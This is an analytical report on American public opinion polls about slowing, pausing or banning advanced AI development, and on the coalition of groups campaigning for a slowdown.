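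In May 2025, an Axios Harris poll of 2,123 adults found that 77% wanted companies to "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time". That wording combines slowness with getting it right, which few people would oppose. AURN News reported the result under the headline *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025), although it doesn't show whether respondents thought the current pace was too fast.

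A Fox News poll from December 2025 has a similar problem. Eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach over rapid advancement (Balara, 2025), which Fox News and Public Citizen summarised as voters wanting to "go slow". Most careful approaches would probably be slower, but a voter might equally have had in mind better testing at the same speed.

These results make it very likely that most Americans would favour slower AI development if it had no downsides for them. They are much weaker evidence of how much slower Americans would want it to be.

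### Should developers pause, or governments ban superintelligence?

The Future of Life Institute also surveyed people about stronger measures. Bryson Gillette ran the survey online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, recruiting respondents through text messages and a survey panel. Respondents first read descriptions of expert-level and superhuman AI. Expert-level AI would match skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks and pursue complex goals on its own. The description of superhuman AI was close to the usual definition of superintelligence.

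The descriptions gave both sides in general terms, and respondents rated specific reasons for and against development. For example, 83% considered curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, while 66% considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. They also read that many researchers believed superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, which may have made them more cautious. Either way, the survey measures what people think after a short briefing, which most voters will not have had when they first hear about a real pause.

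Respondents then rated several approaches to AI development. According to Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development and 64% supported an "immediate pause" until the technology is proven safe. At least 37% must have supported both, although a pause would stop the work that regulation would allow to continue slowly. Among people who work in AI or machine learning, heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, yet 52% of them also supported unrestricted development. The 64% is therefore best understood as the share of people who would accept a pause, and probably fewer would choose one over slow, regulated development.

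A separate question asked respondents to choose one option for how superhuman AI should be developed. Again, 64% chose a cautious option: 30% thought nobody should ever develop it, and roughly 34% would allow it only once there is agreement that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. Respondents were slightly less cautious about expert-level AI, which 17% would never allow and 40% would allow only under the same condition.

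This is stronger evidence than the support for an immediate pause, because respondents had to choose one position. It also fits the terms of the Statement on Superintelligence, which the institute launched three days after publishing the survey. The survey suggests that a conditional prohibition of that kind could win a majority, while a permanent ban would start with less than half as much support.

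These answers are compatible with the CBS News result. Few people want to stop AI development as a whole, and a larger minority objects to one particular product of it. A university survey supports this reading. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 26.5% of 2,519 adults surveyed in October 2025 agreed that creating AI is wrong regardless of its potential benefits, while 49.5% disagreed. The survey's description of AI included self-driving cars and apps that recommend films. More people, 35.6%, agreed that it would be irresponsible not to create AI.

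Many people who object to superhuman AI also expect it to be built. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 67% thought it would be developed and only 23% thought something would prevent it. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who spoke to the Associated Press about its poll, fears losing his job to self-driving trucks, but said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". People who share his resignation may tell a pollster they want a pause, but they have little reason to campaign for one.

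### How opinion has changed since 2023

Majority support for slowing AI development dates back to at least August 2023, when 72% of voters preferred a slowdown in a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, cited by Public Citizen. The Ipsos poll of March 2026 found slightly lower support, at 66%, but the two polls asked different questions, so the gap is not evidence that support has fallen.

Repeated questions are a better guide to how opinion has changed. The questions below cover harm, jobs and regulation, not the pace of development. The first two rows come from an annual survey by Bentley University and Gallup, described in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). The others compare Quinnipiac's polls of April 2025 and March 2026, and the regulation row comes from the trend tables of Quinnipiac University Poll (2026).

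| View | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% | 31% | 39% |
| The same, among people aged 18 to 29 | 30% | 36% | 47% |
| AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives (Quinnipiac University Poll) | – | 44% | 55% |
| AI will lead to fewer job opportunities | – | 56% | 70% |
| The government isn't doing enough to regulate AI | – | 69% | 74% |

Americans clearly became more negative about AI between 2025 and 2026. In Gallup's data, though, they had grown more positive over the previous two years, while the technology advanced rapidly, and the decline returned opinion almost exactly to its 2023 level. The public could become more positive again, particularly if people come to associate AI with a medical advance or a growing economy.

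In Gallup's polling, the share of adults under 30 who think AI does more harm than good has risen by 17 points since 2023. The share among all adults has barely moved, so older adults must on average be slightly less negative than they were three years ago. The share of young adults with at least some trust in companies to use AI responsibly fell from 30% in 2025 to 20% in 2026.

AP-NORC conducted its poll after the attack on Hugging Face, Amodei's essay and weeks of public argument about slowing down. The share who thought AI was developing too fast was still about the same as Pew had found in February. The polls asked different questions, which could hide a shift in either direction, but there is no sign of a surge. One possible reason is that most people already thought AI was moving too fast, so the summer's events could have strengthened their opinion without adding to their number.

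### Party

Majorities of both parties think AI is moving too fast, but the gap between them varies by poll. It was 22 points in the AP-NORC poll and 5 points in YouGov's poll at the end of May. Between the two polls, President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax", which might have persuaded some Republicans to worry less.

That explanation is open to doubt because the two pollsters used different samples and questions, and a similar gap already existed on related subjects. In March, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans told Quinnipiac that they were very concerned about AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) found around the same time that 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate it. But the parties hardly differed in the university survey of October 2025, in which 48.7% of Democrats and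 47.0% of Republicans considered AI very or extremely risky for society. One pollster would have to repeat the same question to show whether Republicans and Democrats are moving apart.

Neither party has gained much from these worries yet. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their party would handle AI better, and 31% of adults approved of Trump's handling of AI.

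The distrust extends to government. In Pew's February survey, 67% had little or no confidence that the US government could regulate AI, according to University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact*, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop it responsibly. Many Americans therefore want more regulation from a government they doubt can provide it. They might welcome a slowdown in principle but distrust whoever is in charge of it.

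### Age and knowledge of AI

The polls disagree about which age group is most worried by the speed of AI. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* reports that in early May, 79% of people aged 65 and over thought AI was advancing too quickly, the highest share of any age group. A third of younger adults thought the pace was about right. The 2025 Axios Harris poll also found older people the most cautious, with 91% of baby boomers and 63% of millennials wanting companies to go slowly. By late September, however, AP-NORC found more concern about AI's speed among people under 30 (70%) than among people aged 60 and over (60%), according to Pointer.

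Young adults may have become more worried about the speed of AI development over the summer. That would match the change in Gallup's figures and an October 2026 poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos. In that poll, 65% of people under 30 thought AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of people aged 40 and over, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. But one poll on pace can't establish a reversal, and differences in wording could explain some of the apparent shift.

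Young adults are also divided. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, the 16% who were willing to see superhuman AI developed under current conditions were disproportionately young and male. The 64% who were unwilling tended to be older, and 27% of them had never used AI tools.

The survey tested respondents on what current AI systems can do. Of the highest scorers, 79% considered possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of the lowest scorers, so lack of knowledge does not explain opposition to advanced AI. But of the respondents who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert, 46% supported unrestricted development, making them one of the groups most open to it. Perhaps confident people are also more enthusiastic about AI, or perhaps many in this group work in the industry and expect to benefit.

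### Worry about jobs

In the September CBS News poll, views differed more by how worried people were about jobs than by age or party. This may be the best indication of why people support a slowdown. In Gallup's 2026 survey, 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% a year earlier.

Fewer people fear for their own jobs. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% of employed people were concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete, up from 21% in 2025. In the Annenberg survey, 41% of employed people were worried about losing their job or some of their hours, with 50% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans worried. In YouGov's poll of early May, 56% of people in households earning under $50,000 a year were worried about losing jobs to AI, compared with 47% of people with higher incomes.

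Polls also differ on whether young people are more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. Quinnipiac found Generation Z, the youngest adults, to be the most pessimistic, with 81% expecting fewer job opportunities. In a May poll, CBS News (2026) found younger people somewhat less likely than older people to expect AI to reduce jobs. Gallup's figure for people under 30 was also slightly below the national average, at 75%, but had risen 13 points in a year.

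Concern about jobs is more widespread than fear of extinction. In the October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, while 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. That 33% is high for such an extreme outcome, but it is well short of the majority who think AI is moving too fast, so some of that majority must have other reasons for their view.

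The AP-NORC poll suggests that many people have more than one reason for wanting a slowdown. About eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and almost as many thought the same about protecting workers. Amodei's proposals address human control far more directly than they address job losses. Developers could meet every safety requirement and still release a system that does Theusch's job well. People who supported a slowdown to protect their livelihoods would then have good reason to want it to continue, while those who had worried mainly about losing control of AI might be ready for it to end.

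## Does public support hold when the costs are stated?

Support for AI safety rules mostly holds when pollsters mention drawbacks such as red tape, slower innovation or an advantage for China. Support for a halt is weaker and depends heavily on which other options the poll offers. But the drawbacks mentioned are usually vague and mainly affect companies, so the polls may overstate support for a slowdown that affected people directly. Evidence on whether support would last comes mostly from other subjects, such as pandemic lockdowns.

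### Why a large majority may be soft

Agreeing with a survey statement commits respondents to nothing, and people do it readily. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that in 2023, 48.9% of respondents thought AI development was too fast, yet 71.0% supported government regulation to slow it down. At least 22% therefore supported the regulation without saying that development was too fast. Even if this included all of the 18.6% who were unsure about the pace, some people who thought the pace was fine or too slow must also have supported the regulation.

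FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports that the public did not have a good grasp of what AI is or how it works. People without a settled view often rely on the reasons given in the question. In April 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 US adults about a pause on some AI research, using more neutral wording than YouGov had, and found 51% support, compared with 58% to 61% for YouGov's versions.

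Views on AI can also change quickly. In a July 2025 poll for Napolitan News Service, 48% of registered voters said programs like ChatGPT were good for America, and 28% said they were bad. By March 2026, both figures were 39%.

### Questions that state a cost

Some pollsters have tried to make the choice harder. In a Fox News survey, 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach to AI development over rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). The sample is one of the better ones, because a Democratic and a Republican polling firm ran the survey together and drew 1,001 registered voters at random from a national voter file. But as Balara summarises the question, it did not tell voters that the US would lose its lead if it was careful, so they could choose caution and still hope to stay ahead.

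The Axios Harris poll of May 2025 included a downside in each option. According to Axios' *Americans to business*, 77% wanted companies to go slowly "even if that delays breakthroughs", and 23% wanted them to move fast even if that led to mistakes. Majorities in every generation chose the slower option, including 74% of Generation Z. "Breakthroughs" is vague, and respondents might have answered differently if the question had mentioned a specific one, such as a cancer drug.

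Change Research asked more directly about losing the AI lead to China in its April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters. Most preferred stricter rules even if that could cede the lead, according to Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Even on those terms, more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. Swartz gives no percentages, so the majority could be narrow.

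It is also unclear how many respondents thought the US had a lead to lose, and ceding it is not much of a sacrifice for someone who believes China is already ahead. In a June 2026 survey, 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI, 12% thought the US was, and a third were not sure (Pew Research Center, *What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026).

In the same survey, though, 43% considered it extremely or very important for the US to lead in AI. The share was 56% among people aged 65 and over and 26% among those under 30. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% rated the importance of US leadership at 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10. Most people seem to want both leadership and safety, but to choose safety when they have to pick one. A credible warning that China was about to overtake the US might still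 change that choice.

### The AI Policy Institute's survey

The AI Policy Institute, which studies public opinion on advanced AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels on 10 and 11 June 2026. It reports a margin of error of 4.2 points. The questionnaire, published as *AI Toplines* (2026), gave arguments for and against several proposals. The table shows five of these proposals.

| Proposal | Objection that respondents read | Support | Oppose | Not sure |
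|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity requirements for developers of powerful AI | Costly compliance and slower development | 70% | 14% | 17% |
| Formal safety review before release | Red tape, slower innovation and too much government control over products | 65% | 19% | 15% |
| Limits on sharing AI with China, Russia and other adversaries | US companies become less competitive, and other countries build their own AI industries | 64% | 16% | 19% |
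| Government testing for national security risks | Too much government influence over companies, and slower American AI development | 59% | 23% | 18% |
| Shared safety standards with other countries | Foreign influence over US companies, and slower progress while China continues without restrictions | 55% | 26% | 19% |

Every proposal won a majority. However, slower development is a cost only to people who like the current pace. Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, so some respondents may have read the objection that a proposal would slow development as a reason to support it.

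International standards won the least support and met the most opposition, with Republicans in favour by 49% to 33%. That question mentioned both China and foreign influence, so the result doesn't show which one put people off. A Fox News poll in May 2026 found voters even more divided. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports that 80% put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation, but only 51% wanted the US to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation, while 49% wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination and six in ten Republicans preferred independence.

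This is awkward for supporters of a long slowdown, which would probably need other countries to take part. More encouragingly for them, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) found in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* that Americans rated US dominance in AI as very important but preferred multinational bodies and public-private partnerships to govern it.

### Costs that somebody else pays

In many of these questions, companies bear the cost. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), by ITIF, a think tank that opposes heavy regulation of AI, criticizes a clear example. Blue Rose Research asked people to choose between helping American workers, "even if that means limiting the amount that American tech companies can profit", and giving tech companies incentives even if they profited while eliminating jobs. ITIF objects that this assumes workers can gain only if companies lose. Whether or not that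 is fair, an ordinary respondent could choose the first option without expecting to pay for it.

Polls on other subjects have shown that support can fall sharply as the personal cost rises. In a 2018 AP-NORC poll on climate change, a majority of Americans were willing to pay an extra dollar a month on their electricity bill, but fewer than a third would pay ten dollars. None of the AI polls above included a personal cost this specific. Pollsters could ask a comparable question about AI, such as whether people would accept a slowdown that delayed treatment for a disease in their own family by two years.

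A survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, documented in *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), came closer to a real debate. It asked 1,202 adults, again from opt-in online panels, about a proposal to require tests of AI programs before anyone used them for important decisions, such as who gets a loan or a job. Respondents read five arguments for the proposal and five against, in alternation. One objection was that testing would hurt innovation and that companies would pass the cost on to consumers.

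Between 59% and 69% of respondents found each objection convincing, compared with between 77% and 84% for the arguments in favour. After considering both sides, 79% still favoured the proposal. Support was lower among independents, at 63%, almost half of whom had heard little or nothing about recent developments in AI. This is good evidence that support for safety testing can persist after people hear the objections, though the proposal concerned everyday uses of AI rather than the development of frontier models.

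### A ban against guardrails

Support for a halt depends heavily on the alternative offered. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) says the survey's central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", but its three questions about a ban, regulatory guardrails and no regulation list no drawbacks for any option. Those three questions still show how people rank the options.

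The proposed ban would make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than existing ones, until research proved them safe. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred guardrails (mandatory safety and security measures for the most advanced models) to the ban by 66% to 21%. They also preferred guardrails to no regulation, by 78% to 8%.

In the Bryson Gillette survey, 64% supported an immediate pause, a policy similar to a ban, but respondents could support heavy regulation as well. When likely voters had to choose between a ban and heavy regulation, only about a fifth chose the ban. Some of the difference may come from the harsher words "ban" and "illegal", or from the briefing that Bryson Gillette's respondents read first.

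The guardrails option also sounded very effective because it included a promise to prevent AI from helping to create bioweapons and from evading human control, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. If people came to doubt that guardrails could do this, more of them might choose a ban.

The AI Policy Institute found the same pattern when it asked about local data centres. Support for a ban was 57% when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, but only 38% when the alternative was data centres with guardrails, including retraining for workers. Opponents of a pause would therefore win more support by proposing regulation than by defending the absence of rules.

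### What experiments have found

A survey experiment gives randomly chosen groups different information and compares their answers, so it can separate the effect of an argument from the views people already held. Few such experiments cover AI policy, and even fewer measure support for a slowdown.

Bingaman and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested whether single-sentence messages changed support for developing AI. Support was 58% with no message, 59% after a sentence about social progress, and 55% after a sentence warning that AI "could spell the end of humanity". These differences are small, but a single sentence is a weak test of whether messages change support.

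In May 2024, researchers tested longer messages on 3,036 Americans. One group read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits for health, work, education and safety, a second read one on its risks in the same areas, and a third read only a definition of AI. The table shows how each article changed answers on a seven-point scale.

| Question | After reading about benefits | After reading about risks |
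|---|---|---|
| Support for further development of AI | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No fall | +0.21 |
| Scientists should understand all future problems before releasing more AI | No significant change | +0.31 |

The researchers give the same two figures, 0.24 and −0.67, for whether the benefits of AI outweigh the risks, so they may have copied one pair by mistake. Either way, warnings changed opinion on regulation and caution, while promises of benefits did not. That should encourage supporters of a slowdown, although participants saw only one side and answered immediately, whereas in a real campaign people would hear both sides for months.

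GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an earlier experiment in which most messages about competition with China barely changed people's preferences. The exception was a warning about the dangers of an arms race, which led to a 27% drop in agreement that the US should invest more in military AI.

More recent evidence comes from focus groups, which can suggest why an argument works but cannot measure how many people it would persuade. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds in which participants rated messages as they listened. In July, liberals found warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei about catastrophic risk fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the researchers replaced those warnings with an account of the attack on Hugging Face, and conservatives took the risk much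 more seriously. Most participants had not heard of the attack.

The researchers also changed other parts of the script, so the attack may not explain the whole difference. Some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China if the US regulated itself, though most of these men supported a binding international agreement. None of these studies told a randomly chosen group that a slowdown would mean less growth or fewer medical advances and then measured whether they still wanted one.

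### Would support last once a slowdown began?

One explanation political scientists give for why support for a policy fades is that voters take cues from political leaders. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), John Zaller argued that when leaders of both parties agree, the public tends to follow, and when they disagree, the voters who pay most attention to politics divide along party lines.

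Americans have not yet divided over AI as they have over climate change. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) describe AI as not polarised. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025) reports that political ideology and media habits predict views of climate science much better than views of AI. In a seven-country survey, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found no effect of ideology on support for AI regulation.

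*In AI We Trust* (2025) found that the link between trust in those who manage AI and support for the technology already differs between liberals and conservatives. The Annenberg Public Policy Center published an assessment that the public is "waiting to see what politicians will do," so many voters may not yet have a party line to follow. If one party adopted a slowdown and the other campaigned against it, some of today's supporters would probably change their minds.

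Support might also fall because a slowdown worked as intended. Christopher Wlezien proposed the thermostatic model in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), and found the pattern in American opinion on defence spending. The idea is that people judge a policy against the level they would like:

demand for more = preferred level − current level

Suppose a voter wants limits on AI to be at 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the current level is 1. Her demand for stricter limits is the difference, 5. If Congress raises the limits to 5, her demand falls to 1, although her preferred level is still 6. If Congress raises them to 8, her demand becomes −2, meaning she wants looser limits.

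Asking whether AI is developing too fast measures this gap. Fewer people would say yes after a successful slowdown, and opponents could present the drop as a loss of support. Pollsters would learn more by asking whether existing limits should stay in place. The model also applies only if people notice the policy change, and many voters might not notice a limit on training runs.

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described what he called the issue-attention cycle. A dramatic event alarms the public, and people become enthusiastic about solving the problem. Then they realise what a solution would cost, lose interest and turn to something else. Downs thought this was most likely when a problem directly hurts only a minority, its causes also benefit many people, and it stops being exciting.

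Fear of losing control of AI fits this description quite well. The attack on Hugging Face was dramatic, but it did not disrupt most people's lives, and many people enjoy using AI products. A slowdown that prevented further incidents would also remove the events that hold public attention. Job losses, however, could hurt many people for years and keep the public interested. Downs also noted that institutions created while interest is high can continue to have an effect after it fades, and a law slowing AI development might do the same.

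### The evidence from pandemic restrictions

Polls on pandemic restrictions offer a test of these ideas because they measured support while people were living with the costs. In Britain, more than nine in ten people supported the first lockdown in March 2020, according to YouGov. About seven in ten people in England supported the second when the government announced it that autumn, but support rose to more than eight in ten for the third, in January 2021.

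Support recovered as hospitals filled and deaths rose, so it did not simply decline with time. In the thermostatic model's terms, people's preferred level of restriction rose with the danger. The issue-attention cycle fits less well, since people were still willing to accept severe restrictions ten months after the first alarm.

The American figures show that overall opinion can stay stable while the parties move apart. In early April 2020, Pew found that 66% of Americans worried more that states would lift restrictions too quickly than too slowly. A month later the figure was 68%, but it had risen from 81% to 87% among Democrats and fallen from 51% to 47% among Republicans. Between the two surveys, President Trump had urged his followers to "liberate" three states with Democratic governors. His words may have influenced Republicans, though the virus had also hit many Democratic areas harder.

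How much a restriction demanded of people also mattered. Petherick and colleagues (2021) studied behaviour in 14 countries and found that people increasingly wore masks but became somewhat less willing to keep their distance from others, which was more demanding.

People would have less reason to tire of a frontier AI slowdown than of a lockdown. Lockdowns kept people from their work, friends and families, while a limit on new models would leave existing products available and most daily routines unchanged. But the benefits of a slowdown would be harder to see. Governments published Covid deaths every day, while nobody can count the disasters that a slowdown prevents. Support for lockdowns recovered in January 2021 because people saw the danger return, and with AI the first clear sign of danger might come too late.

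Lockdowns were also much shorter than some of the proposed slowdowns. The British government began to ease its first lockdown after about seven weeks, and by the third, vaccination had begun and people could see how the restrictions might end. An AI slowdown might need public support for years, and several current proposals have no end date.

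## Who supports a slowdown, and what divides them?

Supporters of a slowdown include the head of a leading AI company, a nurses' union, a former Tea Party leader and a democratic socialist senator. Most of them think a few companies are building powerful AI too fast and with too little outside control. They disagree about which dangers matter most, whether development should slow or stop, and how much to trust the companies.

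### Who the supporters are

People who work on frontier AI mostly fear losing control of it. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July asked only for tools to slow development later, but some staff want a slowdown now. Irreplaceable's campaign page, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, quotes several of them. Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, wrote in September that AI might kill everyone and "we need to slow down". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

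Several campaign groups share this fear. The software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Netherlands in May 2023 and named it after the Future of Life Institute's letter. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the institute is now PauseAI's largest single funder. According to Sonntagsblatt's *PauseAI*, the German branch wants a treaty that includes the US and China and pauses work on the most powerful systems until there is broad consensus that they are safe and under democratic control. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Stop AI, a small American group, wants to ban artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most tasks.

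These groups have had trouble reaching people who don't already follow AI. ControlAI now pays YouTube creators to make videos, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that one of them drew 1.6 million views. All the videos on ControlAI's own channel drew a combined total of just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026.

The Future of Life Institute has changed its message to reach a wider audience. Its Statement on Superintelligence already had signers as far apart as Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and the conservative activist Steve Bannon. *'Protect what's human'* (Combs, 2026) describes the $8 million advertising campaign that followed. One advertisement asks whether children will grow up with human friends and teachers. Another praises the hands that built America and closes with a call to "regulate AI", a much milder demand than the institute's own. The campaign's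 backers include Megan Garcia, who sued Character.AI and Google over the suicide of her son, who had talked at length with a chatbot.

Unions worry about surveillance as well as job losses. Waging Nonviolence (2026), an activist publication, reports that Amazon uses nine mandatory technologies to monitor nearly 400,000 delivery drivers. A frontier slowdown would not remove these technologies, because they already work. Parents and faith leaders have also organised. Ekō's *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* (2026) credits them, workers and AI experts with a declaration that puts people at the centre of AI development.

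On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders objects to both the power of AI's owners and the danger of the technology. In June he proposed that the public own half of every AI company. He plans to reintroduce a bill next year to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to an Axios report relayed by HotNews.ro in *Senatorul american Bernie Sanders va declara Inteligența Artificială drept urgență națională*. On the right, the former Tea Party leader Amy Kremer chairs Humans First, a conservative group that began inside the Center for AI Safety, as the Miami Herald reports.

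Opponents of data centres are the easiest group to organise, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. They are also the least certain to support a slowdown, since many object to a particular building and its effect on their electricity bills. If they block it, the same chips could still be installed in another state.

| Supporters | Main worries | What they want |
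|---|---|---|
| Signers of "Pacing the Frontier" | Losing control of automated AI research | Preparation for a possible slowdown |
| Dario Amodei | Losing control of AI, and its misuse | Pacing |
| PauseAI | Human extinction | A pause by treaty, until AI is safe and under democratic control |
| Irreplaceable | Jobs, children, surveillance, climate and extinction | A pause in all frontier development |
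| National Nurses United, a partner in Irreplaceable's walkout | Jobs and patient care | A pause |
| Bernie Sanders | Jobs, corporate power and extinction | A pause in advanced AI and a prohibition of superintelligence |
| Future of Life Institute and its signers, from Rice to Bannon | Catastrophe, and harm to families and work | A prohibition of superintelligence with conditions for lifting it |
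| ControlAI | Human extinction | A prohibition of superintelligence |
| Stop AI | Human extinction | A prohibition of artificial general intelligence |
| Data centre opponents | Electricity bills and local disruption | Local limits on construction |

### The campaign to freeze AI

Irreplaceable is trying to turn these separate complaints into one movement. At the start of December 2026 it launched a seven-figure campaign, modeled on the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s, to halt all frontier AI development, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Phil Aroneanu, its executive director, said a pause would give a slow-moving Congress time to write good laws. He thinks the no-restrictions position is already untenable and will collapse suddenly.

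The nuclear freeze appeals to campaigners because its demand was simple. The Nation's *Freeze AI!* (2026) argues that it drew millions of ordinary people into decisions that experts had kept to themselves, and that nobody needs "to understand linear algebra" to object to what AI companies are doing. Conservatives remember the freeze less favorably, and *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement* (Rothman, 2026) repeats the columnist Charles Krauthammer's verdict that it was an idea of "unmatched strategic vacuity". The comparison is also imperfect because the nuclear freeze would have bound both the US and the Soviet Union, whereas a halt ordered by Congress would bind only companies within reach of American law unless other countries joined.

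Irreplaceable's demands have hardened quickly. When it launched in August, it promised supporters "a say", "a stake" and "a slowdown", and defined the slowdown as preventing AI systems that pose existential risks. Pacing could satisfy that definition. By the time it called a national walkout for 20 October, its slogan was "Freeze AI Now". Its walkout partners included National Nurses United, the Women's March, the climate group Sunrise Movement and Stop the AI Race, a safety campaign.

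Irreplaceable's timetable is much slower than its slogan suggests. *Our Plan* sets aside 2027 for agreeing a shared agenda with labour, consumer, child safety and climate organisations, and 2028 for pressing candidates to endorse it. A new president and Congress would then pass legislation in 2029, with binding rules in force by 1 January 2030. That schedule is realistic for a mass movement, but Amodei feared in September that a disaster could be only months away, and a pause meant to give Congress time would have to begin well before 2029.

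Critics also question how much of the movement is spontaneous. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign* reports that Irreplaceable offered organisers $2,000 a week, does not disclose its donors and employs a strategist who also works for the Center for AI Safety. Protos is openly hostile, and political campaigns often pay organisers. Veterans of established climate groups also helped launch Irreplaceable, and a nurses' union has its own reasons to join. But the founder of an AI safety fellowship said Irreplaceable originated from the Center for AI Safety, where Humans First also began. If so, one research nonprofit helped start organisations for both the left and the right, and the coalition's breadth is weaker evidence of independent demand than it looks. Irreplaceable could answer much of this criticism by naming its donors.

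### Agreeing on a measure without agreeing on the reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described this kind of coalition in 1995 as an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on a particular decision but disagree about the principle behind it or leave the principle unstated. One person may support a law protecting an endangered species because God made the species, and another may support the same law because the species might yield a medicine.

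In 2021, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy. Researchers were often divided between those who studied near-term harms, such as biased algorithms, and those who studied long-term dangers. Stix and Maas argued that both camps could cooperate on selected policies without giving up their own views.

PauseAI's American branch welcomes people with any concern about AI, provided they agree with its proposed solutions, its organising director, Felix de Simone, says in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* This saves effort, because the group doesn't have to persuade a nurse that superintelligence is near or a safety researcher that hospital staffing matters more.

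Such agreements are weakest when circumstances change, because the members then need reasons to decide what to do next. A company opposed to a slowdown could also promise cheaper electricity to a data centre's neighbours, or royalties to writers, and each group would have to decide whether it had wanted a slowdown or only a better deal. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which researches protest movements, told Transformer that the climate movement holds together because its factions share one overall goal, limiting global heating. She was unsure whether people worried about AI could agree on an equivalent. "Freeze AI" is an attempt to provide that shared goal.

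The economist Bruce Yandle described another kind of alliance in 1983. Baptists in the American South wanted laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers liked the same laws because they could make money selling illegal alcohol without competition. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to act, and the two groups could support the same laws without meeting or even liking each other.

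In a 2023 essay, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen divided supporters of AI regulation into Yandle's Baptists, who were sincere safety campaigners, and his bootleggers, who were AI executives who wanted protection from competitors. Andreessen's own side also has commercial interests. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman are among the backers of Leading the Future, a network of political committees that launched in 2025 with more than $100 million to support pro-AI candidates.

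Yandle's theory suggests reading a law's details, since a bootlegger, who stands to profit from the law, wants a particular version of it. A total halt would cost Anthropic a great deal, but a law requiring tests that Anthropic already runs could cost it little and its competitors more. The theory doesn't show that a law is bad because somebody profits from it.

### Present harms or extinction?

Some safety advocates fear that a broad movement would forget about the risk of extinction. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, thinks their best assets are expert credibility and the public's general support for regulation, and that a badly run popular campaign could lose both. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, expects allies with a poor grasp of the subject to overwhelm the experts, citing arguments over data centres' water use as an example.

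Alex McCoy, who leads Humans First's work with the left, replies in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that Congress will legislate on AI anyway and that the groups that organise will shape the result. He thinks job losses, surveillance and extinction risk all stem from a few investors and executives gathering power without limits.

Safety advocates clearly need allies. In a 2025 poll by Seismic, extinction came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group, and the Stop the AI Race protest in San Francisco in March 2026 drew a couple of hundred people at most. But in the legislative framework it issued that month, the White House asked Congress to protect children, restrain electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and educate Americans about AI. Congress could do all of that and satisfy many of the people in Irreplaceable's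 coalition without slowing any training runs.

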